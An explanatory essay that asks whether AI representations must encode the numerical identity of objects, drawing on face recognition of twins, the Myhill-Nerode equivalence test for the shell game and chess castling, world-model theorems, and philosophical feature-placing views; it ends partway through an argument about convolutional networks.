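# Whether learned AI representations must encode stable object identity to serve their function

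## What it means to encode the identity of an object

An artificial neural network turns an image, a sensor reading or a text into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Engineers call those numbers a representation of the input. Some tasks need a representation only of features, such as how hot a room is or whether a picture has stripes in it. Other tasks seem to need a representation of individual objects, so that a system can treat the object in front of it as the same one it dealt with yesterday. Which tasks need this depends a good deal on what "same", "represent" and "function" mean.

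A smoke detector sounds when particles reach its sensor, and it needs no record of any particular thing. A phone with face unlock must open for its owner and stay locked for everyone else. Someone who lent a friend a cup and wants that same cup back has an even stricter requirement, because an identical cup from the same shop will not meet it.

### Being one thing and being exactly alike

"The same cup" can describe two cups that match in every respect or one cup seen twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) calls things qualitatively identical if they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical if they are one thing rather than two. A cold pan that heats up changes in quality but remains numerically the same pan. "Object identity" here means numerical identity.

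By Leibniz's Law, if $x = y$, then every property of $x$ is a property of $y$. Almost nobody disputes this for properties compared at a single time. The converse, that things that share all their properties must be one thing, is controversial. A system that recognises things by their looks relies on a rough practical version of the converse, treating a close enough resemblance as a sign that there is only one thing.

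Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says that the phone's camera projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to make a depth map and also takes an infrared image. The phone turns both into a "mathematical representation" and compares it with the one it stored when the owner enrolled. Apple puts a random stranger's chance of unlocking the phone below one in a million, and says that the chance is higher for a twin or a sibling who looks like the owner. A perfect duplicate would get in as easily as the owner. The phone therefore stores a signature, a pattern that the owner's face has and few other faces have, which does not determine which person is showing it.

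In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2022), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested face recognition algorithms for the US standards institute NIST on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly match two unrelated people of the same sex once in 10,000 comparisons. At that threshold, five leading algorithms wrongly matched identical twins more than 99% of the time. Algorithms that did better on ordinary mugshots did no better on twins. A few did tell twins apart, but they also failed to match different pictures of the same twin.

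Resemblance also differs from identity formally. Identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C, but matching within a threshold is not transitive. If faces A, B and C lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line, a matcher that accepts any pair less than 1 apart will accept A with B and B with C but reject A with C. The relation it computes therefore cannot be numerical identity, though a match can be very good evidence of identity.

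Real twins are not perfect duplicates, and some of these failures occur because the matchers miss visible differences. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve matchers on image pairs from 80 sets of celebrity twins. Half the pairs showed one person twice and half showed both twins. The matchers got between 73% and 77% right, compared with 50% for guessing. (These results are better than those of NIST's algorithms partly because Zang and colleagues set the threshold using other twins instead of the general population.) In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, people with unlimited viewing time averaged 93% on controlled frontal photographs, and often named moles, scars or freckles as the deciding feature. In another study it reviews, a network was more accurate than nearly all of the human participants, so it is not settled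 whether people are better than networks at telling twins apart.

Zang and colleagues then erased a distinguishing skin mark from one twin's pictures and changed nothing else. The matcher they examined gave the original and edited pictures almost the same numbers, and they got the same result with two other sets of twins. The network made almost no use of the mark, though it was visible in the original image. A better network could use the mark to tell those twins apart, but no network, however good, could tell a true duplicate from the original by appearance, because the duplicate would have the mark too.

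The lent cup's history sets it apart from its double in the shop. People care about such histories from an early age. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed young children a machine that appeared to copy any object but was really a conjurer's cabinet into which an accomplice slipped replicas. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of them refused to have the special object copied, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. If the copy looked identical to them, its appearance cannot explain that preference.

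### Six capacities

Wanting the original back draws on several capacities at once. Roughly from the least demanding to the most, they are:

1. Registering a feature: responding to the presence of some property. Someone walks into a kitchen and smells gas.
2. Grouping: treating several features or image regions as belonging to one object at one moment. A handle sticks out on one side of a milk carton and a rim on the other, and the person at the table sees one cup behind it.
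3. Persistence: retaining information about an object after sensing it stops. The cupboard door closes, and the person who closed it still knows that there is a cup inside.
4. Individuation: treating two objects as two, even when they look alike. A waiter sees two matching cups and brings two saucers.
5. Re-identification: treating an object met again after a gap as the one met before. A traveller lifts a black suitcase off the carousel as the one she checked in.
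6. Having a concept of identity: being able to think about whether this is the same thing or only one just like it. The traveller wonders whether somebody with the same model has gone off with hers.

A system can do some of the things on this list without the others, and the later items do not always require the earlier ones. A smoke detector only registers a feature. (Philosophers speak of feature-placing when a system represents a feature at a place without representing anything that has it.) A program that outlines the objects in a single photograph does grouping but carries nothing over to the next photograph. Persistence can occur without individuation: someone who remembers that there is a cup in the cupboard may be unable to distinguish it from another that takes its place. If a colleague shuffles the waiter's two cups while the waiter isn't looking, the waiter still knows that there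 are two but can no longer re-identify either.

A phone with face unlock re-identifies its owner when it treats a returning face as the enrolled one, but it may fail to individuate its owner and her twin. This usually causes no problem because most owners have no double nearby.

Some of these capacities do depend on others. Re-identification requires persistence, at least in the thin form of a stored trace to compare with the new encounter. The trace can be a description that any matching object would fit, or an object file, which is a temporary record that stays attached to one object while its features change. A concept of identity requires some grasp of individuation, because the traveller can't worry about whether a suitcase is hers or its double unless she can think of them as two. It doesn't require success at re-identification, because she can have this worry without being able to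 settle it.

Re-identification also needs a rule, explicit or not, about which changes a thing survives. A cup survives losing its handle but not being ground to powder. Many philosophers tie such rules to kinds of thing, so that "is it the same?" is short for a question like "is it the same cup?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts countable kinds with stuff such as snow or gold, for which "how many?" has no answer. Smoke is also stuff, which is one reason why there is no individual object that the detector fails to identify.

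Countable kinds raise their own puzzles. If a cup's handle breaks off, what remains was previously only a part of the cup. Now the cup and that part fill the same space with the same atoms, and philosophers still argue over whether they are one thing or two. A robot that fetches cups doesn't need to settle that question, but it does need a rule that gets ordinary cases right.

### Learned representations and how researchers study them

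Engineers do not usually write such rules into a network by hand. A network consists of layers of simple units that multiply incoming numbers by adjustable weights and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score, called the training objective, that measures how well the network does its task. Engineers use "representation" to mean an internal encoding of data that the network can use to perform some operation (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). In an image classifier, early layers may come to respond to edges and later layers to parts of objects. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input, such as a face. A face matcher classifies two photographs as the same person when the distance between their embeddings falls below a threshold.

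The objective shapes what gets into the embedding. Nguyen (2026), in *AHAN*, added a "triplet loss" to a standard face-recognition objective. In its usual form, this loss takes a photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else, and computes

$$L = \max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $m$ is a margin, which Nguyen set at 0.5. Training lowers $L$, and $L$ reaches zero only when the other person lies farther away than the same person by at least the margin. If $n$ shows a stranger, gross features such as the shape of the face will often do the job. Nguyen often made $n$ the person's own twin, and then they will not.

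Nguyen reports 92.3% accuracy on identical twins, against 88.9% for the best earlier system. The new network also had added parts for comparing facial regions and the two halves of the face, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the objective. Zang and colleagues suspected that the common practice of mirroring some training images made twins harder to tell apart, since a mole could then appear on either cheek. Retraining without the mirroring raised accuracy only from 76.5% to 78.6%, which was not statistically significant. They also suspected the scarcity of twins in the training data, which seems more likely to matter, though they did not test it directly.

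Knowing how an embedding came about does not settle what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle (the internal pattern of activity) from its content (the external object or condition the pattern stands for). An embedding that hardly changes while a person turns her head or grows older is a stable vehicle, but its content may still be a type of face rather than that particular person.

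Correlation between an internal state and an object does not settle what the state represents. Landau and Keren discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If dogs usually cause a certain internal state and a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too, why does the state represent dogs, and not dogs-or-badly-lit-horses? The same question arises for an embedding that either of two twin sisters can cause. It may represent one sister and misrepresent the other, or it may correctly represent a look that they share.

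Researchers commonly use two tools, probes and ablations. A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. An ablation removes or scrambles information inside the network to test whether performance depends on it. For example, a household robot might have two matching cups in view, Anna's and Ben's, and a probe might be able to read from the robot's internal activity which is which. This would show that the information is available, but not that the robot uses it. If the robot starts bringing Anna the wrong cup once the information is scrambled, then the task of fetching Anna's cup depended on it. The task of fetching any cup did not depend on it if the robot still does that as well as before.

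Williams and colleagues ask for this further step, defining a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information and so drive appropriate behaviour. Their example comes from research on language models. Early studies used probes to read from a model's activity whether a sentence was true, and treated the result as the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it, and later researchers altered the activity to check whether the model used it.

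Ablation can also mislead. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that one removal technique cannot separate the content a researcher is targeting from other content that correlates with it. In the robot's case, an attempt to delete "Anna's cup" might instead delete "the cup on the left".

### Three senses of function

"Function" can mean what training rewarded, or what a person or another part of the same system later uses the representation for. In biology, it usually means the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait.

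Landau and Keren explain why philosophers of representation came to rely on the word "function". Teleosemantic theories answer Fodor by tying content to function: a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it is in error when anything else triggers it. Classical versions derive function from evolutionary history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. This case is awkward for classical theories because Swampman has no evolutionary history, so his states would represent nothing. Neural networks have no evolutionary history either, but Nicholas Shea's more permissive theory also lets functions arise from learning and design, so a trained network can have them.

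In the biological sense, whether a response is correct can depend on which individual is present, even when the mechanism detects only a signature. Suppose a ewe recognises her lamb by its smell, and ewes who fed only their own lambs left more offspring. Selection then favoured the response because it brought milk to the ewe's own lamb, so feeding another ewe's lamb with exactly the same smell would be an error.

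Whether a face embedding must distinguish identical twins depends on what we count as its function. Training rewarded the network for separating the people in a collection with hardly any twins, and a signature was enough for that. In the training sense, then, the embedding doesn't have to distinguish twins to serve its function. But if a woman uses the same network, with its weights unchanged, to keep her identical twin out of her phone, the embedding has to distinguish the two sisters to serve her purpose. Apple advises people with this concern to use a passcode.

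## When a task requires identity to be encoded

Suppose that yesterday the household robot watched Anna put her cup on the left of a shelf and Ben put his matching one on the right. If they had swapped sides, the shelf would look the same today. The robot can ignore who put their cup where if it only ever has to fetch any cup, but not if it may have to fetch Anna's, because it would have to reach left in the first case and right in the second.

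### The equivalence test

A system's input history is everything it has received so far. A continuation is any further sequence of inputs, including questions and requests. Two input histories are equivalent for a task if the task requires the same response to every possible continuation after either history. The robot's two input histories are equivalent if the task is to fetch any cup, but not if it is to fetch Anna's cup.

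This definition makes "must" precise. If two histories are not equivalent, a system that is always right and cannot look back at its past inputs must be in a different internal state after each one.

To prove this, let $h$ and $h'$ be two such histories. Some continuation $c$ then requires different responses after $h$ and $h'$. Suppose the system is in the same state after both histories. Its next state and its response depend only on its current state and the next input, so $c$ takes it through the same states and produces the same response in both cases. That response is wrong in at least one case, so the system is not always right. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the system would then give each response with the same probability in both cases and would sometimes be wrong.

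The system also needs only one state for each class of equivalent histories. Equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same input follows each of them, so a designer can give each class a single state and write a consistent rule for moving between states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved these results in the late 1950s for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for a task has exactly one state per class, and any two smallest automata differ only in the names of their states. The same argument works for machines with more than two responses.

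A task requires a system to encode identity if at least one continuation calls for different responses after two histories that differ only in which of two look-alike individuals ended up where. Showing that no such continuation exists can be harder than finding one, because a continuation that separates the histories may be long. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) used the Myhill-Nerode theorem to test whether sequence-generating networks had recovered the automaton behind their training data. In one of its examples, the shortest sequence that separated two states had four steps and others had up to 30, so checking only the next step would not have distinguished the states.

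The test compares histories of inputs, so a task can require a system to keep, at most, what its inputs revealed about which individual is where. If someone swaps Anna's and Ben's cups while the robot is switched off, the robot receives the same inputs as if nobody had touched them, so no robot could respond differently in the two cases.

Statisticians have a related notion, the sufficient statistic, which is a summary of some data that keeps everything in the data that bears on a given question. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, the standard example is the belief state

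$$b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t),$$

the probability of each possible state of the world given the agent's history. As *Belief Memory* (2026) explains, the belief state is sufficient for choosing actions. It can also contain more than a task needs. The robot's belief state might include the probability that Anna's cup is on the left, which is useless if people only ever ask for a cup. The equivalence test finds the minimum.

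### The shell game

In the shell game, a dealer hides a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. The player has to say where the ball is. *MET-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI models track changing situations, treats the ball's position as the whole state of the game and the swaps as actions that change it. If the ball starts on the left and the dealer swaps left with middle and then middle with right, the ball ends on the right.

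Two shuffles are equivalent for this task exactly when they leave the ball in the same place. There are three places, so a memory with three states, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, is enough. A state can be "ball in the middle", which doesn't identify a particular cup. It doesn't identify a particular ball either, since the right answer would be the same if the dealer had replaced the ball with an exact duplicate.

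Now suppose the dealer asks, "Which cup began on the left, and which in the middle?" Three cups have six possible arrangements, and each gives a different answer, because the places of two cups determine the place of the third. The player therefore needs six states, or about 2.58 bits. The six arrangements look exactly alike and differ only in which cup is where, so for this question the player must encode the cups' identities.

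A yes-or-no question can require just as much. Suppose the dealer pauses, makes some more swaps, and then asks whether every cup is back where it began. For each possible arrangement at the pause, some sequence of swaps would return every cup to its starting place, and the same sequence would leave any other arrangement out of order. A player who could not tell two of the six arrangements apart would therefore sometimes answer incorrectly.

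| Question after the shuffle | States needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| How many cups are there? | 1 | 0 |
| Where is the ball? | 3 | 1.58 |
| Which cup began on the left, and which in the middle? | 6 | 2.58 |
| Is every cup back where it began? | 6 | 2.58 |

The scene is the same in every row. The number of states the player needs also depends on when she learns the question. She needs three if she knows beforehand that the dealer will ask only about the cup that began on the left, but all six if she learns only afterwards which cup to find. The same reasoning applies to systems that must answer whatever people ask about a scene.

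These counts assume that the player can recognise each swap. On video she has to work out the swaps from the motion of the cups, which seems to make identity necessary again, because seeing a swap means seeing which cup went where. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) introduces VET-Bench, a benchmark of artificial shell-game and card-game videos in which the farthest an object can move from one frame to the next, $d$, is less than half the smallest distance between objects, $\Delta$.

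Under that rule, a player who wants only the ball can store the last location of the cup that hides it, and look for the nearest cup in the next frame. The right cup is at most $d$ away from that location, and every other cup is at least $\Delta - d$ away, which is more than $d$. The player re-identifies one cup across a very short gap, by place alone, and never has to distinguish the other two. (A state of this kind represents a role, "the cup with the ball", whichever cup that is.)

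### Knights, kings and rooks

Judging whether a chess move or a claim to a draw is legal can depend on the identity of some pieces but not others. The identity of White's two knights doesn't matter. Two games could open with only knight moves, with White's knights trading squares in one game and returning to their own squares in the other. If Black's knights finish where they started in both games and White then advances the same pawn one square, the two boards look alike and the same moves are legal on both.

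In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time. Under the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE, the international chess federation, two positions are the same if the same player is to move, pieces of the same kind and colour stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same, so it doesn't matter which white knight is which. Positions from before a pawn's advance can't come up again, because pawns never move backwards. If two games reach the same position right after a pawn advance, and differ only in which white knight came from where, the same rulings apply to any moves that follow. A program that referees games therefore doesn't need to record where each knight came from.

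Castling, by contrast, depends on whether the king and rook have moved before. The king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. A player loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and cannot castle with a rook that has moved. If White's king moves away and back, the board looks as it did before, but White can no longer castle.

Whether White can castle can also depend on which rook is present. In one game, the rook in White's right-hand corner has never moved and White has lost the other one. In another, Black captured the right-hand rook in its corner, White recaptured, and the left-hand rook later moved to that corner. The two boards can look exactly alike, but White may still be able to castle on that side in the first game and cannot in the second. A referee program that stored only the kinds, colours and squares of the pieces would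 make mistakes.

A chess program can do this without following each rook around the board. It can keep a flag that means "White may still castle on this side", and turn the flag off when the king moves or when any piece leaves the corner or is captured there. The first piece to leave the corner or be captured there must be the original rook, so the flag records the relevant fact about the rook's identity, even though it is only a yes or no attached to a corner of the board.

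### Limits of the test

The first limit of the test, which the castling flag illustrates, is that it requires a distinction but no particular format. A shell-game player could number the six arrangements from 1 to 6 in any order and learn how each swap changes the number. She could then answer every question in the table, though no part of the number would stand for any one cup. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar point about agents that make almost no avoidable errors and keep no unnecessary distinctions. Such agents must draw the same distinctions where these matter for decisions, but each can use its own code as long as the codes can be translated in both directions. Nayebi also shows that tests that fall into separate blocks favour a matching separation of information inside the agent. This could encourage a division into objects if each block concerned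 one object, but the blocks could equally concern rooms or times of day.

The proof also assumed that the system cannot go back to its past inputs. Someone with a video of the shuffle doesn't need to follow the ball, because they can rewind when asked where it is. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) contrasts recurrent networks, which compress the past into a running state, with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, which may keep the past inputs themselves. A transformer that still has the whole shuffle available can wait until someone asks before working out where the ball is.

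Liu and Lee prove that, for five or more identical objects, deciding whether a shuffle has returned every object to its original position is among the hardest problems in a complexity class called NC¹. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for videos of every length unless it outputs intermediate steps.

Liu and Lee also tested vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in text, on videos with three objects and five swaps. All the existing models they tested, from early 2026 or before, scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. Gemini-3-Pro had scored 80% on the shell-game clips in an older benchmark, but on many of those clips a model could find the right cup by its looks. When Liu and Lee kept only the clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap,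 its score fell to about 31%.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it applies to five or more objects and most of the models were already much worse after a single swap. Some models answered without visible reasoning, and others reported swaps that never happened. When Liu and Lee trained a model to write out the object's path before answering, it scored above 90%. The written path was a running record of the object's position, which is what a player with no access to the past would have to keep.

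A mark in the environment can also replace memory. If the player puts a sticker on the cup that began on the left, she can find that cup at the end without having watched the shuffle. This is consistent with the test because, with the sticker in place, the same later inputs can no longer follow both histories, so the player never has to give different responses to the same later inputs.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give the example of a reader who folds down the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. They prove that if seeing one thing guarantees that the agent saw another earlier, we can delete an observation from the record without losing any information about what comes next. They also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest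 path marked on the grid earned more reward than an agent with 64 per action that could see no path. But a marked path also shows the way to the goal, so having less to remember may not fully explain why fewer weights were enough.

Finally, the proof applies to systems that are always right, and few are. A shell-game player who merges two of the three states can give at most two different answers, so if the ball is equally likely to be in each of the three places, she can still be right up to two thirds of the time.

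Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, calculate how far an agent that does nearly as well as possible can merge its states. In their setting, an agent reaches the same observed situation in two environments that call for different actions, and nobody tells it which environment it is in. They measure the difference between the agent's memory states in the two cases by total variation distance, which is 0 if the memory states have the same probabilities in both and 1 if they never overlap. This distance is at least

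$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i} g}$$

(or zero, if that expression is negative). Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the agent's expected score can fall short of the best possible score, $\rho$ is the minimum chance that a good agent reaches the situation, $\gamma^{t_i}$ is the discount on rewards that arrive after $t_i$ steps, and $g$ is how much worse a wrong action is than a right one.

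For the robot at the shelf, suppose $\rho$ and the discount factors are 1 and bringing the wrong cup loses one point. If the robot falls at most 0.1 points short, each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance must be at least 0.8. If it guesses, it falls 0.5 points short, so the bound drops to zero and its memory need not differ between the two environments. The theorem also requires that no single action be good enough in both environments. For example, if Anna doesn't mind being brought both cups, the robot can bring both without remembering whose is whose.

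Nayebi's results cover agents that do well on average over a set of tests, each of which is a bet on one of two outcomes. If the better side of a bet wins 90% of the time, always choosing the worse side reduces the agent's wins by about 89%. If the better side wins 51% of the time, the same mistake reduces them by only about 4%. An agent can therefore have a good average and still merge histories that only such close bets would separate. The results also don't require it to distinguish histories that no test separates.

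### What "general agents contain world models" proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents able to pursue many different goals must have learned a model of their environment. This might seem to mean that the agents must also represent the objects in it. The term "world model" is also used for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

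They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state, takes a goal as part of its input and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Somebody who knows only how the agent acts on different goals can then estimate any of the transition probabilities. If the true value is $p$, the estimate is off by at most

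$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the depth is 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value for a perfect agent and within 0.1 for an agent that succeeds half as often.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot throws a ring at a hook and the ring catches 30% of the time. The robot must choose between two goals for its next 100 throws, "at most $r$ catches" and "more than $r$ catches", and it shows its choice by its first action. A perfect agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and switches at $r = 30$, where "at most $r$" becomes more likely, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which makes the estimate rougher.

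This argument doesn't work for agents whose goals extend only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one, may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agent can pick the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals. This violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that when an agent has uneven abilities, its behaviour can certify only some of the transitions. Where the agent does badly, its model may be wrong or it may just have planned badly.

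None of this requires the agent to divide the world into objects. In the theorem, the states are members of a set, with no internal structure. The six numbered arrangements of the shell game are an example. A table listing where each of the three possible swaps takes each number has 18 entries and is enough to predict every shuffle perfectly, yet none of its entries is about a particular cup. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about causes. If a state consists of two variables, the transition probabilities generally don't reveal which one influences the other at a given moment, so an agent can achieve its goals perfectly without knowing which does.

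The theorem also takes the list of states as given. Someone who models the shell game has to decide whether exchanging two identical cups produces a new state. If it does, the model includes the cups' identities from the start, and an agent that is assumed to see the complete state can see which cup is which. If it doesn't, the agent has nothing to learn about their identity.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. Partial observability matters here because an agent with a partial view can't tell look-alike cups apart at a glance. But the agent in the proof needs to know only the probability in question. It picks the likelier of two goals with its first action and can then move at random,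 because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. An agent can therefore pass Cifuentes's test by knowing how a swap rearranges cups, without keeping track of anything, including which cup is where now.

Dividing a model into objects may still be useful in practice. Ten cups can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so a table of arrangements would need that many rows, while a list of where each cup is needs only ten entries. A system that learns from limited experience may well do better with the list. This advantage concerns how much storage and learning a model requires, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not address.

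## Registering features without representing objects

A system that keeps a list of cups must already treat them as separate things. A weather map just shows conditions at each place, such as rain over one town and fog over the next, and people can use it without asking whether it is the same fog as yesterday's. Some philosophers think perception starts out this way, registering features at places without representing objects, and one has argued that image-recognition networks never do more than that.

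### Snow here, water there

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson named this way of describing the world in *Individuals* (1959). In most simple statements, the speaker picks out a particular thing and describes it, as in "Anna's cup is chipped." A speaker who says "it is raining here" or "there is snow there" doesn't pick out a particular thing. Strawson called these feature-placing sentences. Han explains that the feature is typically a general kind of stuff, neither a particular thing nor a property of one.

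If the snow in a garden melts overnight and fresh snow falls before morning, "there is snow there" is true on both days, just as it would have been if the old snow had stayed. By the equivalence test, a system that only has to report where there is snow can treat the two histories alike.

### Quine's child

The American philosopher W. V. Quine applied a similar idea to children's first words in *Speaking of Objects* (1957), and developed it in *Word and Object* (1960). Adults use "mama" for one person who comes and goes, "red" for a colour that many things have, and "water" for a kind of stuff. Quine thought that an infant uses all three words in the same way. She has learned how much of what goes on around her counts as mama, red or water, and she says the word when some of it turns up. When her mother returns or another red thing appears, the infant in his view registers only more mama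 or more red, just as an adult would think of more water.

A word such as "apple" is harder to master because, as Quine put it, it divides its reference. The child must learn both what counts as apple and where one apple ends and another begins. Water added to water is still water, but two apples put together are not an apple. This difference lies in the words, not in the stuff they apply to. "Shoe", "pair of shoes" and "footwear" cover the same goods in a shop, but ten shoes make five pairs, and "how many footwear?" has no answer.

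Quine pointed out that a child who says "apples" in front of a heap of apples may have learned it as a word for apple in heaps, much as "warm water" is a phrase for water in a certain condition, rather than as a word for individual apples. She could use "-s" correctly for a long time before anybody noticed. To find out, adults have to get her to talk about "that apple", "the same apple" and "another apple". These expressions, along with plurals, pronouns and quantifiers (words such as "some" and "every"), make up what Quine calls the apparatus of individuation. Quine (1973) repeats in *The Roots of Reference* that a child must master such words before it is beyond doubt that she is speaking of objects.

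Quine looked for meaning in what speakers say and when they say it, so he held that they refer to objects only once they have the apparatus. Suppose a child eats an apple and her father hands her one just like it. She says "apple", which is right whether her word stands for individual apples or for apple stuff. Her usage begins to suggest individual apples only when she denies that it is the same apple and agrees that it is another.

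Using quantifiers also requires keeping track of whether two descriptions apply to the same object. "Anna picked some apple and Ben ate some apple" can be true of two different apples, but "there is an apple that Anna picked and Ben ate" is true only if a single apple meets both conditions. Quine's slogan was "no entity without identity". A speaker who has no standard yet for what counts as the same apple or a different one has not yet referred to an apple.

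Continuations in the equivalence test can be Quine's questions about sameness or requests that call for an action. A toddler who puts down one of two matching toys and later goes back for that particular one has distinguished them without the word "same". Quine conceded in *Word and Object* that, without clearer criteria, it is hard to say how far a child grasps the identity of physical objects before she can divide reference. Experiments are needed to determine whether infants begin with features alone.

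### Features at places

The philosopher Austen Clark, in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), argued that the senses place features too, before language is involved. If someone sat in the dark and looked at a single point of light, hue, saturation and brightness would describe every difference in what she could see. With a second point, the description also has to include where each colour is. Even smells have places of a sort, since a dog can follow a deer's scent in the direction the deer took. Levine, in *Thoughts on sensory representation*, describes Clark's sensory representations as using "proto-singular terms" for regions of space and time around the perceiver. These representations work roughly like pointing to a place and attributing a feature to it, as in "red there" or "cold here".

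Another reason Clark added places was what philosophers call the many-properties problem. A system that registers only which features are present will be in the same state whether it is shown a red square beside a green circle or a green square beside a red circle.

| What the system records | Red square, green circle | Green square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | red, green, square, circle | red, green, square, circle |
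| Features at places | left: red, square; right: green, circle | left: green, square; right: red, circle |

Cohen (2004), in *Objects, Places, and Perception*, points out that "something is red" and "something is triangular" do not together entail that one thing is both. Yet people can find the only red triangle among red squares and green triangles, so their visual systems must assign the colour and the shape to a single item. Cohen expresses the missing information as the identity $a = b$, where $a$ is red and $b$ is triangular. For Clark, $a$ and $b$ are places, so the identity holds whenever red and triangular occur at the same place.

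A separate detector for each combination would also solve the problem. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 kinds of detector, and adding ten textures would raise the number to 1,000. Attaching features to places needs only 30 kinds, one for each colour, shape and texture, repeated at each place. Neither solution requires the system to represent an object.

Recording which features are at which places is not enough when something hides part of an object. If a milk carton covers the middle of a white cup, a feature-placing system can record white on each side of the carton, but not that the two patches belong together. Treating them as one scattered region doesn't avoid the problem, because the system would have to group the patches to pick out that region from all the others.

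Movement causes a similar difficulty. Cohen cites the philosopher Susanna Siegel's example of a basketball flying from a player's hands to the basket. A feature-placing system registers the ball's colour and shape at one place, then at the next, and so on. On Clark's view, the information that a single ball travelled the whole way must come from outside sensation, so that, in Siegel's words, visual experience "stops short". Cohen adds that infants as young as one month can follow things visually, and that Clark needs to explain what makes this possible.

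How much it matters that a system registers features without representing objects depends on the task. A camera that has to stay pointed at a ball can turn towards the nearest patch of orange in each new frame. It would follow a row of orange lamps lighting up in turn just as well, though nothing moves along the row. A referee who has to say which player threw the ball must connect the ball's successive positions into one path. A full record of features, places and times may contain enough information to work out that path, but a person or system still has to connect the positions.

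Clark's view has the most trouble with cases where two things occupy the same place. Cohen imagines a fine red mist and a grainy green mist that drift into the same region. If people can see that the fine mist is the red one, they can't be assigning the features to the region, because all four features are there.

Cohen supports this with an experiment in which Blaser and colleagues superimposed two striped patches at one spot on a screen and gradually changed the colour, tilt and stripe width of each. People could follow one patch through these changes and keep its features apart from the other's, though neither patch moved. Someone who thinks features are assigned to places might object that each feature belongs to a much smaller spot, too small for the patches to share. Cohen replies that this fails for stripe width, because a small enough spot doesn't contain enough of the pattern to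 have one.

In *Feature-Placing and Proto-Objects* (2004), Clark kept feature-placing, which he considered probably the most primitive kind of mental representation, and contrasted it with a richer system that can follow four or five items wherever they go, as long as they stay perceptible. These items are "proto-objects" because the system follows them without the rules a language provides for counting and re-identifying things of a kind. If Clark is right, a system that lacks Quine's apparatus may still do more than place features.

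### Lopes on convolutional networks

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, leaves much less room in between. His subject is the deep convolutional network, a type of image-recognition network that slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. Each filter responds wherever it meets its pattern. His argument runs roughly as follows:

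1. These networks learn by abstraction as the classical empiricists described it, keeping what examples have in common and dropping their differences.
2. Abstraction of this kind produces only groupings by similarity, which the networks build from pixels upwards.
3. Groupings by similarity never add up to a meaning that is exactly the same from one use to the next.
4. Concepts need such meanings, because otherwise they could not enter into logical relations.
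5. To represent objects, a system needs concepts and Quine's apparatus of identity and quantification.
6. The networks therefore don't represent objects unless a further system supplies the apparatus.

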